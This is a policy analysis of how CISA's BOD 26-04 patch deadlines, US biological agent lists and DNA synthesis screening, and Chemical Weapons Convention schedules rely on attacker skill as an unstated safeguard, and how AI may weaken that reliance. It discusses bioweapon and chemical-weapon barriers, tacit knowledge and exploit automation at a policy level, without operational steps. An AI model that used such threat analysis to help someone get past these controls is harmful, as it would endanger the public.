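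CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) gives AI as one reason for the change, because attackers' use of it "may further narrow the time defenders have to react" after a patch comes out. Another reason is that agencies should concentrate on the flaws that pose the highest risk and put off the rest. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quotes a blog post by two CISA officials, who add that AI is vastly increasing the pace at which people discover flaws. These reasons concern speed and volume. CISA does not argue that attacker skill has become a poor safeguard, so the move away from attacker skill is more a result of the directive than its declared aim.

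### From four answers to a deadline

An agency needs the answers to four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the machine over a public network?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- Does exploiting it give total control of the machine, or only partial control?

The official matrix in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* has 16 rows, one for each combination of answers. The table below condenses them. "Check" means the agency must also look for signs that someone has already broken in.

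| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in KEV, not exposed | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and check | 3 days | 3 days and check |

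A flaw has a three-day deadline if, and only if, at least three answers are adverse. In the other combinations, the KEV catalog has the most influence. Adding a flaw to the catalog shortens the deadline in seven of the eight possible cases and adds the check in the eighth. Total control has the least influence, and on its own it leaves a flaw in the "next upgrade" tier.

A flaw in Ivanti Sentry, a gateway for mobile devices, shows how the matrix treats an urgent case. According to SC Media's *CISA gives agencies 3 days to patch maximum severity Ivanti vulnerability*, the flaw let an attacker on the internet run commands with full rights without logging in. CISA added it to the catalog the day after issuing the directive. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* advises analysts to count such flaws as automatable. For an exposed server, all four answers are therefore adverse, and the matrix gives three days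 and a check, which matches the deadline CISA set. The deadline would still have been three days if nobody had yet attacked the flaw or if the server had been taken off the internet, because in either case the other three answers are enough.

If a flaw on an internal records server also gives total control, but an attacker has to adapt the attack by hand to each target and CISA knows of no attacks, the agency can wait for the next scheduled upgrade. If an AI agent could do the adapting, the flaw would count as automatable and the agency would have 60 days. On an exposed server, the same change would cut the deadline from 14 days to three. A shortage of skilled attackers can therefore still give an agency more time, but only by keeping a flaw from counting as automatable.

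### A catalog that waits for a victim

CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* had 1,484 entries by the time of a review the agency published in August 2026, and additions in 2025 were about 20% above the trend of the previous two years (Lagonsin, 2026, *CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits*). The review supports basing patch deadlines on exposure and known exploitation. CISA found that most compromises came from opportunistic criminals who scanned the internet for exposed, known flaws and did not use advanced tradecraft (Help Net Security, 2026, *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*). However, the review covers fiscal years 2024 and 2025, so it mostly describes attackers who had weaker AI models than those available in 2026.

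A flaw enters the catalog only after someone has attacked it. A flaw that has so far been too hard for anyone to exploit stays out, and usually has a longer deadline as a result. This is a kind of skill discount, though it is based on what attackers have done, not a forecast of what they can do. The discount ends once the skill becomes common and attackers exploit the flaw, which is too late to protect the first victims.

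The correction can also be slow. Garrity writes in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that evidence of exploitation is often available days, months or even years before CISA lists a flaw. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells a competing catalog, but the law firm Wiley sees the same gap. Its *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) points out that CISA's guidance does not deal with flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them, or with flaws that have no patch.

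The PHP flaws of October 2026 are a recent example. On 21 October, US agencies were already urging people to install the fixes, according to *US agencies urge fixes for programming language flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The order to patch came later, after evidence of exploitation. Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) reported on 27 October that civilian agencies had until Thursday the 29th. By then, twelve days had passed since the earliest attempts Amazon recorded.

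The effect of a late listing depends on the other three answers. For an exposed machine with an automatable flaw that gives total control, the agency loses only the check for intruders. For an internal machine with the same flaw, the deadline before listing is 60 days instead of three. Internal machines therefore depend on the catalog most, and an attacker already inside the network can reach them.

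### When most attacks can be automated

The question about automation comes from Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which replaces a numerical score with a decision tree. An analyst answers a few questions, and each combination of answers leads to an action. In the version that CISA (2022) offered to organisations, the questions covered exploitation, technical impact, automation, how widely the organisation's mission relied on the system, and effects on public well-being. The four outcomes ran from "Track" to "Act". BOD 26-04 keeps the first three questions in some form, adds public exposure and attaches compulsory deadlines. It leaves out the questions about mission and public well-being, so a server that pays benefits and one that publishes canteen menus can have the same deadline. Leaving them out makes the answers easier to automate but weakens the link between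 the tier and the harm an attack would do.

A flaw is automatable if attackers can reliably automate four steps: finding targets, preparing the attack, delivering it and exploiting the flaw. CVSS 4.0 also has an Automatable metric, and gives a self-spreading worm as an example. CERT/CC's *Correspondence between Automatable v2.0.0, Value Density v1.0.0, and CVSS v4* says that SSVC's developers proposed the metric to the CVSS community, revised it after feedback and copied the changes back into SSVC. A vendor's answer for CVSS should therefore work for SSVC too. Under the directive, rating a flaw automatable shortens the deadline in six of eight cases.

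The security company SecPod lists possible reasons for answering "no". The vulnerable component may be impossible to find by searching a network, or common security settings may block the attack's route. Standard protections such as address space layout randomisation may stop the exploit. Preparing the attack "may require human direction for each target". This last reason is effectively a skill discount, and AI agents undermine it most directly. The other reasons concern the network or a defence that engineers can inspect, so they should remain valid for longer.

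Analysts can also disagree about a single flaw. PHP2Shell let attackers run code remotely, which points to "yes" under CERT/CC's advice, but address randomisation defeated most of the public exploits, which points to "no". Until CISA listed the flaw, the answer determined whether the deadline for patching an exposed server that an attacker could take over completely was three days or 14.

If AI made every flaw automatable, automatability would no longer distinguish one flaw from another, and the "next upgrade" tier would be empty. At one large agency that CISA analysed, 60% of the flaws were in that tier, CyberScoop reports. All of them would move to a 60-day deadline, and others would move from 14 days to three. The agency could still rank its flaws by exposure, exploitation and control, but it would lose most of the relief that was meant to make the three-day deadlines manageable. This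 is an extreme case, and some flaws will stay hard to automate because of where they are. But CISA expects that attackers will be able to automate the full chain, according to Help Net Security.

FedRAMP, the federal programme that certifies cloud services for government use, already requires providers to assume that attackers can automate exploitation unless they have evidence to the contrary (*Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting*, 2026). CISA's older SSVC guide also has no "unknown" option, but under that guide CISA chooses whichever answer seems most reasonable to assume. FedRAMP puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the longer deadline. Providers can still get more time by putting a defence in front of the flaw, so they get credit for something an engineer has built and can test.

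Attacker skill still matters under FedRAMP's rules, though. Providers must also judge whether a flaw is "likely exploitable", and one factor they should consider is how easily an attacker could exploit it. FedRAMP tells them that most flaws found by scanners are unlikely to be exploitable. A provider could therefore accept that an attack can be automated and still set the flaw aside because it looks difficult to exploit.

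Defaults matter because many flaws have no official answer. CISA says it publishes the three answers about the flaw itself for every CVE number, so agencies need to work out only their own exposure. But Garrity counts such answers for 45.8% of CVE numbers. Old flaws may explain much of the gap, but an agency still running old software has to judge those flaws itself.

Another weakness is that the matrix rates flaws one at a time. Securin, a security company, objects that a flaw in an internal system that gives an attacker only partial control gets a relaxed deadline, even if the attacker could combine it with an exposed, automatable flaw to take over a whole network. SSVC's own guidance says that when an attack needs several flaws, automation should be judged for the whole chain. The objection is more serious now than when CISA first adopted SSVC, because AI models can now build such chains.

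### Predicting attacks from earlier attacks

Instead of waiting for the KEV catalog, organisations can forecast which flaws will enter it. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also runs, gives each published flaw a probability that attackers will try to exploit it in the next 30 days. A statistical model trained on records of earlier attacks calculates this probability from features such as the vendor, the type of flaw and whether exploit code is public. Organisations can use EPSS to decide what to patch first among flaws that nobody has attacked yet, although it is not one of the directive's four factors.

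EPSS does not score attacker skill, but its estimates reflect how often attackers exploited each kind of flaw when skill was scarcer. Suppose attackers used to exploit 10 in every 1,000 flaws of some kind, so the model gives each a probability of 1%, and a company patches early only above 2%. If AI raises the true rate to 30 in 1,000, or 3%, the company should patch all of these flaws early, but the old model still puts them below the cut-off.

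The model's ranking of flaws would probably become less accurate too, since AI agents exploit some kinds of software much more easily than others. Public exploit code may also become a weaker predictor as more attackers use AI to write their own. But the model's predictions also reflect what attackers choose to attack, and easier access to skill changes those choices less. Retraining on recent attacks would correct the probabilities without changing any rule, though like the catalog, it would depend on attacks that had already happened.

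### Can agencies patch in three days?

Organisations were slow to patch even under the older deadlines. Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, which CISA's officials cite, found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the KEV catalog in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose to 43 days, about fourteen times the new deadline for the most urgent flaws. These figures are not specific to federal agencies. Cybersecurity Dive reports that critical infrastructure organisations using CISA's scanning service did better, cutting their average patching time from 60 days to 30 in the two years to August 2024. Lagonsin says such organisations have since become faster but still miss CISA's recommended deadlines.

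Wiley's lawyers call the new deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". Tod Beardsley, who once ran the KEV section at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. The check for intruders adds to the work. Under the recommended timetable, as Inside Privacy summarises it, an agency should establish within two hours of a KEV listing whether the flaw needs the check, collect evidence and install the patch within a day, and finish a report on any intrusion within 72 hours. AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* reports that the agencies have already had severe cuts to their budgets and staff.

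Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, replied that agencies will be able to meet the deadline, and that this is why CISA did not choose 24 hours. He also offered help with the checks. The main support for his view is the analysis of the large agency, where only 1% of flaws needed a fix within three days. Butera and Beardsley could both be right, because 1% of a very large number of flaws may still mean an emergency every week or two. That share would grow if more flaws became automatable or entered the catalog. Agencies had faced very short deadlines before. The Record reports that in February 2026, four months before the directive, CISA gave them four days to fix one flaw in SolarWinds' help-desk software and three days to fix another.

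Agencies had 180 days to prepare, and the deadlines become binding on 7 December 2026. In the first days of that month, there appeared to be no public figures on how many agencies were ready. The PHP order in October was the most prominent trial of a short deadline, but how many agencies met it does not seem to be public either. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the extent of successful attacks was still unclear when CISA issued the order.

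Cloud providers face a more definite penalty. FedRAMP (2026) had planned to make its new vulnerability rules mandatory in June 2027, but moved the date up to 7 December 2026 after the directive. Providers that are not ready can keep their certification under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it.

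## Biological agent lists and risk groups

Biological tiers apply to named pathogens and toxins, some of which have been on the same lists for decades, whereas a patch deadline applies to a flaw that someone can remove for good. Several bodies keep such lists for different purposes, such as protecting laboratory staff and deciding which medicines to stockpile. Most of their published criteria concern how much harm an agent does, how it spreads and whether doctors can treat it. A few also mention how hard an agent is to produce or spread deliberately.

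An agent list can depend on attacker skill even if its criteria never mention skill. Rules about who may hold an agent protect the public only to the extent that attackers have to get it from someone who holds it.

### What each scheme rates

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sorts agents into four risk groups for laboratory safety. The definitions appear in the National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010). Group 1 agents do not cause disease in healthy adults. Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat. Group 3 and 4 agents cause serious or lethal disease, for which treatment or prevention may exist in Group 3 but usually does not in Group 4.

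Risk groups are designed around laboratory accidents, which involve no attacker, so they don't count attacker skill as a safeguard. For the same reason, they are a poor guide to deliberate misuse. Anthrax ranks among the greatest security threats, yet under the standard US safety manual it requires only level 2 or 3 of four containment levels.

The US select agent list has a security purpose. Anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer a listed agent must register with the government. The U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* requires the health secretary, when deciding whether to list an agent, to consider its effect on health, its contagiousness, and how well drugs and vaccines work against it. The secretary may also apply "any other criteria" that seem appropriate, such as the needs of children, and so may consider attacker skill but does not have to.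 The Department of Agriculture keeps a similar list for threats to animals and plants.

By 2008 the list had grown to 79 agents, according to *Trimming tiers*. Two years later President Obama ordered the two departments to sort it by risk and consider shortening it, and the Federal Experts Security Advisory Panel's *Recommendations Concerning the Select Agent Program* (2010) advised them on how to do so. The revised list had 66 agents, thirteen of them in a new Tier 1 for agents with "the greatest risk of deliberate misuse" and the most potential for mass casualties or severe economic damage. Officials chose the thirteen by considering possible casualties and economic damage, communicability, infectious dose, and any past or current interest in using the agent as a weapon. Laboratories that hold Tier 1 agents must meet extra requirements for physical security and staff reliability.

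The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, has a separate scheme for deciding where to spend money on preparedness. *Public Health Assessment of Potential Biological Terrorism Agents* (Rotz, Khan and colleagues, 2002) describes how it began with a meeting of experts in June 1999. The experts considered illness and death, the potential to reach large populations, public fear, and the need for special preparations such as stockpiles. They counted the "ability to mass produce and distribute a virulent agent" as part of the potential to reach large populations. Category A agents get the highest priority, Category B agents get more limited improvements in areas such as surveillance, and Category C is for possible future threats.

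According to *Comparison and Analysis of Biological Agent Category Lists*, a threat formula used in the EU also scores production potential, and Russia's criteria include the possibility of mass production.

The Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinate their export controls, has a list of pathogens and toxins whose export requires a licence. The list does not grade the agents or give a reason for each entry.

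| Scheme | Harm | Contagion | Treatment or prevention | Ease of production or dissemination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH risk groups | Yes | Yes, as community risk | Yes | No |
| US select agent list | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named, but the secretary may add criteria |
| Tier 1 | Yes | Yes | Not named | Not named, but past interest in weapons counts |
| CDC categories A to C | Yes | Yes | Yes, as special preparations | Yes |
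| EU threat formula | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Russian categories | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Australia Group list | No reasons on the list | No reasons on the list | No reasons on the list | No reasons on the list |

### How much ease of production changes a rating

The CDC scheme counts ease of production, but difficulty does not outweigh severe harm. Two of the six entries in Category A have the lowest rating for production and dissemination in the published table, while nine of the ten entries in Category B are rated higher than those two. Rotz and colleagues point out that some Category B agents would be easier to mass-produce than one of the Category A agents, but would do less harm.

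If AI made all agents easier to produce, Category A would change little, because it already contains the gravest ones. Category C is more exposed to such a change. It holds agents that the experts did not consider a high risk at the time but that might become one later, and the CDC planned to deal with them only through general preparedness.

The experts did not rate how likely anyone was to use a particular agent, because they had no information about that. They also left out genetically engineered agents, because they could not predict their nature well enough to plan a medical response, such as stockpiling a treatment. The difficulty of making these agents was not the reason, but someone who sees only the final list might take their absence as a sign of low risk.

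The EU formula gives production even less weight for severe agents:

T = (B × M × A × D) − Tr + C

T is the threat level, B a base score, M mortality, A the ability to spread through the air, D the ability to spread between people, Tr the available drugs and vaccines, and C production potential. The formula multiplies the main measures of harm and spread together but adds production potential only at the end.

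Suppose a severe agent scores 3 for B, M and A, 2 for D and Tr, and 1 for C, giving it a threat level of 54 − 2 + 1 = 53. If production becomes much easier and C rises to 3, the level rises by about 4%, to 55. A mild agent with A of 2 and every other score at 1 starts at 2 − 1 + 1 = 2, and the same change doubles its level to 4. With these hypothetical scores, easier access to skill could change the order of the mild agents, but the severe one would stay far above them.

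The base score also depends on the CDC's category, so the formula counts ease of production twice. An assessor who updated C for AI but kept an old CDC category would correct only part of the rating.

### Where skill enters without a mention

The select agent rules restrict who may hold an agent. They work best if obtaining the agent is the main obstacle and any way around it takes rare expertise. Their protection depends on that expertise, although the criteria for listing agents do not mention it.

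Suppose 100 people want to misuse a listed agent. Ninety could get it only from a registered laboratory, and the rules stop nine in ten of them. The other ten have enough expertise to do without a laboratory's stock. The rules then fail to stop 19 people (9 + 10). If expertise became easier to acquire and 30 more people could do without that stock, the rules would fail to stop 46 (6 + 40), although the list, the locks and the background checks had not changed. These numbers are invented, and the real share of people with such expertise is probably far smaller, but they show how a possession rule can become less effective even if every agent on the list belongs there.

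In 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a US federal advisory panel, warned that DNA synthesis was quickly lowering the barriers to acquiring pathogens. DNA synthesis means making genetic material to order from a written sequence. The board was worried about technology in general, and AI adds to that worry if it supplies the expertise people need to use such material.

Tier 1 also depends on skill because it considers whether an agent has a history as a weapon. An agent may lack that history because nobody wanted to use it, or because past programmes found it too difficult. In the second case, past difficulty makes the agent less likely to be placed in Tier 1. The KEV catalog has a similar weakness, but CISA can add a flaw within days, whereas the select agent list changes through formal rule-making after a review every two years.

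The CDC's planners expected their categories to change. Rotz and colleagues wrote that an agent could be added if populations lost immunity after a disease disappeared, and that a rating could be lowered if vaccine stocks improved. Both examples concern the public's defences, and the paper gives no example in which attackers become more capable.

Lowering a rating can be difficult too. In *Trimming tiers*, Wells, Grisham and Parker found published criteria for adding an agent to the list and for placing it in Tier 1, but no clear public procedure for taking one out of Tier 1. If regulators responded to AI by moving more agents up, they might have trouble moving them down when treatments improved. The extra security rules would then keep burdening the laboratories that develop those treatments.

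### Rating expertise in the open

The National Academies' 2018 biodefence study handled skill more transparently than any of these lists. Its committee rated possible misuses of biotechnology, not named agents, on four factors:

- **Usability of the technology** covers how easy and costly it is to use and how fast it is developing.
- **Usability as a weapon** covers production and delivery, the scale of casualties and how predictable the results would be.
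- **Requirements of actors** covers access to expertise, access to resources and the size of organisation needed.
- **Potential for mitigation** covers how well a government could prevent an attack, recognise it, trace it and deal with the consequences.

An assessor can use this framework to revise a rating without starting again. If AI made expertise easier to obtain, the expertise entry would change, and the ease-of-use entry might too. Changes to the entries for resources, organisation and mitigation would need separate evidence, and AI could also help defenders with mitigation.

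The committee weighed the factors by judgement, and the framework supplies no formula, so two groups of experts could agree that AI had made expertise easier to acquire and still disagree about how much to raise the overall level of concern. The framework also counts skill under more than one heading, which makes it easy to adjust for the same change twice.

In March 2025 the Academies published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a report focused on AI tools trained on biological data. The committee found that existing tools could design relatively simple biological molecules but not a new virus, and that physically making anything they designed remained a separate obstacle. It recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which the government decides in advance which new data sets or capabilities should lead it to reassess the risk.

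An if-then rule addresses a weakness of the 2018 ranking, which recorded the bottlenecks but left it to others to notice when one had eased. The rule ties the review to an event instead of a date. But someone still has to watch for the event, and the 2025 triggers mostly concern data and design tools. A chatbot could become much better at helping a beginner through practical work without setting them off. The committee's findings about capability are also 21 months old, which is a long time in AI.

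### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Whether the lists can still reasonably rely on skill as an unstated safeguard depends largely on how much weapons work requires tacit knowledge. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) compares the large American and Soviet programmes with smaller ones run by Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She argues that money, equipment and scientific literature did not guarantee success in any of them. In her account, results depended on whether experienced people worked together for years and whether managers let them share what they learned.

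Secrecy made this harder, because a programme that hides from inspectors or the police tends to split its staff into separate groups, limit what each group knows and avoid outside advice. These precautions also stop know-how from spreading within the programme. If this explanation is right, part of the difficulty comes from hiding, and better instructions would not remove that part.

Kathleen Vogel, who studies how governments assess weapons threats, reached a similar conclusion. In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Vogel criticises the assumption that threats grow in step with biotechnology. Vogel interviewed scientists about prominent experiments that officials had cited as proof that dangerous work was becoming easy. The scientists had relied on skills that their laboratories had built up over many years and that the published papers did not describe. A paper can therefore make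 a result look easier to repeat than it is. In 2018 the two scholars applied the same reasoning to the gene-editing method CRISPR, which US intelligence officials had described as cheap and widely available.

However, an attacker may not need to acquire all this know-how personally. A commercial kit packages a step that once took practice, and a service company performs the step for its customers, so the skill lies with the supplier's staff. AI could further reduce the skill users need by helping them choose among products, interpret results and work out why something failed. Brent and McKelvey's work on language models supports this view, as does Active Site's trial, in which many novices succeeded at growing cells with only the internet to help them.

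Defenders of the tacit-knowledge view can answer that a kit makes one step easier but the customer must still combine the steps. The same trial found no clear benefit from AI for completing a sequence of tasks. Companies also design and support their kits and services for routine work, because they want repeat business from ordinary laboratories.

Much of the disagreement is about scale. The historical cases mostly involve producing weapons that could cause mass casualties, while many of the warnings about AI concern small groups. Rotz and colleagues noted in 2002 that small attacks might be more likely than large ones because they are less complex. If skill becomes easier to acquire, small attacks could plausibly become easier well before large ones become feasible. A scheme with a single tier for "biological misuse" would hide that difference.

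The dispute remains open, but the firmest conclusion for policy is that possession controls should not be the only barrier. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work suggests watching for experienced people and for teams forming. The argument about kits and services supports checks by suppliers, because when someone buys skill from a company, the company can check the sale.

### From names to sequences and functions

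A list of names is easy to enforce because a laboratory can check whether it holds a listed agent. But organisms vary, and scientific names do not always clearly separate dangerous ones from harmless ones. The biosecurity board therefore asked in 2006 whether regulators could replace the list with a system based on what genetic material does. It also wanted Congress to repeal a criminal statute that defined an agent only by how closely its sequence resembled a known one.

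A 2010 National Research Council study distinguished between assigning a sequence to a known agent (classification) and determining how an organism would behave from its sequence alone (prediction). The study concluded that science could not yet support oversight based on prediction, because an organism's ability to cause disease depends on many genes acting together and on its host. It considered classification more practical. Prediction has improved since then, partly because of AI, but regulators still need a rule that a company can apply to thousands of routine orders.

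US rules have moved towards sequences and functions in stages. According to the eCFR, the online federal rulebook, the select agent regulation now covers whole organisms as well as nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) that can produce an infectious listed virus or the toxic form of a listed toxin. The rule still depends on a list of named agents and toxins, but it extends to genetic material that could do the same harm.

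Federal guidance for DNA suppliers went further in 2023. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), explains the guidance, which uses the term "sequence of concern" for a sequence that contributes to an agent's ability to cause disease or to a toxin's effects, whether or not the agent is on a regulated list. Screening therefore depends on what a sequence does, and a sequence no longer escapes attention just because experts once thought its source too difficult to misuse. This removes one way of counting attacker skill as a safeguard.

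But function is harder to judge than a name. Many genes that help a microbe infect a host also have ordinary roles, and vaccine researchers have good reasons to order them. With a broad definition, people have to review more orders, while a narrow one covers little more than the old list did.

Tucholski (2026), in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, argues for going beyond sequences as well, with oversight that considers a system's properties, intended use and deployment setting. Synthetic cells range from simple biochemical assemblies that cannot reproduce to systems with a genome, so neither an organism's name nor its sequence is enough to determine how risky they are. Such oversight would follow the hazard more closely, but it requires case-by-case judgement, which a supplier can't exercise on every order.

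Research oversight has also widened. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports the principles behind a July 2026 policy, as NIH director Jay Bhattacharya described them: some categories of research are too risky to pursue, the whole biomedical research enterprise must assess and monitor risks, and researchers, institutions and funders are accountable for reporting them. A duty on the whole enterprise covers more research than one that applies only to holders of listed agents.

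### Screening rules at the end of 2026

Synthesis screening means that a supplier checks the order and the customer's identity before making or sending genetic material. It matters more as skill becomes easier to acquire, because an AI system can give advice but cannot supply the material. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* notes that the Academies' 2018 study listed the re-creation of known pathogens among the most pressing biodefence risks. Screening adds a check on re-creating pathogens from ordered genetic material, a route that possession rules were not designed to cover.

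Nucleic acid synthesis screening was voluntary for most of its history in the United States. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces it from federal guidance in 2010, through industry standards that companies updated in 2017, to revised guidance in 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI then made screening a condition of federal research funding. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) presented the resulting rules as a way to manage the risks of AI in biology.

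Under the 2024 framework, suppliers would first check orders against federally regulated agents and then, from October 2026, apply a wider definition of sequences of concern, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The second step never took effect as planned. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement for the framework, and the government missed its deadline for issuing one by 15 months.

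The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, came out on 5 November 2026. Organisations that receive federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from approved suppliers. The requirement also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make genetic material in the customer's own laboratory. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the policy will take full effect in October 2027.

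An approved supplier must send orders through a verified screening system, check its customers' identities, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the main change from 2024 is the move away from suppliers vouching for themselves. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list and method for identifying sequences of concern, and test the screening systems. The health and agriculture departments will keep a public list of approved suppliers.

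This makes the tier easier to update than a list in a statute. If NIST learns that a type of sequence matters more than people thought, it can revise the standard. The policy requires a review at least every four years, which is slow compared with AI development, but NIST can revise the standard sooner. NIST's work depends on funding, and a later administration could withdraw the policy.

An organisation that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. But the duty applies only to laboratories and companies that take federal money. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which also works on biological threats, wants Congress to extend it to all suppliers. Bipartisan bills were pending in the Senate and the House in November.

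Support for such a law is unusually broad. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories of an open letter, along with Nobel laureates, security experts and leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA. The AI companies have an interest in a safeguard that operates outside their own products. Careful screening costs money, so the DNA companies have an interest in rules that also bind their competitors.

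Other governments are working on similar rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a US advocacy group, reported in January that the European Commission had included gene synthesis screening in its biotechnology bill. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) examines efforts in Britain and New Zealand. Hopkins expects US requirements to influence foreign suppliers even without a treaty, because those that want American customers would have to meet them. Hopkins also recommends aligning the US rules with ISO standards.

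## Chemical schedules and quantity thresholds

Lists of biological agents put little weight on amounts because the agents, unlike toxic chemicals, can multiply. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the main treaty against chemical weapons, most duties depend on the tonnage of a chemical as well as on whether it is listed. The convention took effect in April 1997 and has 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, collects governments' declarations about their chemical plants and sends inspectors to check them.

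### A ban that needs no list

The treaty's ban applies whether or not a chemical is on a list. Under the official text, OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, every toxic chemical and every precursor (an ingredient of a toxic chemical) counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons. Under this rule, known as the general purpose criterion, an ordinary industrial chemical is legally a weapon if someone means to poison people with it, and a newly invented poison is covered from the day someone makes it for that use.

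The general purpose criterion does not count the skill needed to make a chemical as a safeguard. It depends on intent and the harm a chemical can do, so the ban stays complete even if AI makes a poison easier to produce. The criterion is hard to apply in inspections, because an inspector can measure the contents of a tank but not the owner's intentions. The treaty therefore adds three lists, called schedules, for routine checks, with a note that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

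### How the three schedules differ

The treaty's guidelines give criteria for placing a chemical in each schedule.

| Criterion | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to the treaty's aims | "High" | "Significant" | A risk, with no adjective |
| Toxicity and other properties | Would enable use as a weapon | Could enable it | Might enable it |
| History as a weapon | Developed, produced, stockpiled or used | Not a criterion | Produced, stockpiled or used |
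| Closeness to a finished agent | Used in the final single stage of production | Used in a final-stage reaction, or otherwise important in production | Important in producing chemicals in Schedule 1 or precursors in Schedule 2 |
| Peaceful use | Little or none | Not made in large commercial quantities | May be made in large commercial quantities |

A chemical can also qualify for Schedule 1 if its structure and expected properties are close to those of a toxic chemical already listed there. States must take the criteria into account, but the treaty has no point system or rule for weighing them against each other.

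A chemical in a lower schedule can be as dangerous as one in a higher schedule. Schedule 3 includes substances that armies used as weapons in the First World War. They have lighter controls because they are useful and industry now makes them in large amounts, regardless of how hard they would be to misuse.

### Who must declare and who gets inspected

A plant has to be declared once it handles more than a set amount in a year, and it becomes open to routine inspection above a second, usually higher amount. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the figures for Schedule 3, and India's national authority for the treaty, NACWC, gives those for unlisted organic chemicals.

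| Category | Declaration | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | All permitted production, except at research, medical or pharmaceutical laboratories that make less than 100 g | All declared production facilities |
| Schedule 2, toxic chemicals marked with an asterisk | Above 1 kg | Above 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | Above 100 kg | Above 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, precursors | Above 1 tonne | Above 10 tonnes |
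| Schedule 3 | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Above 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one that contains certain elements | Above 200 tonnes |

NACWC's *Thresholds* describes the inspection thresholds as "generally 10 times the declaration thresholds", although the ratio for Schedule 3 is less than seven.

Schedule 1 also limits each state to a total of 1 tonne of these chemicals, held only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Most permitted production must take place at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres. The vessel size limit restricts output in the same way whether a novice or an expert runs the facility, so AI does not weaken it.

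The duties become lighter from one schedule to the next. Inspectors may spend up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 site after giving at least 48 hours' notice. At a Schedule 3 site, they may spend up to 24 hours and must give at least 120 hours' notice. OPCW staff choose Schedule 3 sites at random, weighting the selection by geography and by what they know about each site.

### Where skill enters

The scheme is based mostly on toxicity, weapons history, industrial use and quantity, none of which change when expertise becomes easier to get. Attacker skill plays an indirect role, and the treaty does not explain its thresholds, so any account of how much its drafters relied on skill is partly inference.

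One way the schedules count attacker skill is by how close a chemical is to a finished agent. They treat a chemical one stage from a weapon more strictly than one several stages away, partly because someone who starts further back has more chances to fail. Suppose a group has a 50% chance of completing any one stage. It would succeed half the time with one stage left and about 6% of the time with four, an eightfold difference. If AI raised the chance to 80% per stage, the group would succeed 80% and 41% of the time, only a twofold difference. The schedules would still put the chemicals in the right order, but the gap between the duties they impose would be too wide.

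These numbers are invented, and AI may not help equally with every stage. In Active Site's biology trial, novices with AI were no more likely to finish a whole sequence of tasks than novices without it. Extra stages also require time, equipment and materials, and they give suppliers and police more chances to notice suspicious activity. Those are good reasons to treat distant precursors more lightly, even if expertise is easy to get.

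Quantity can also stand for skill, since tonnage thresholds identify organisations that could support a military programme. States must declare and destroy chemical weapons production facilities, but the treaty's definition of these excludes plants with a capacity below 1 tonne a year. The definition reflects a concern with arsenals, although using a smaller plant to make weapons is still illegal.

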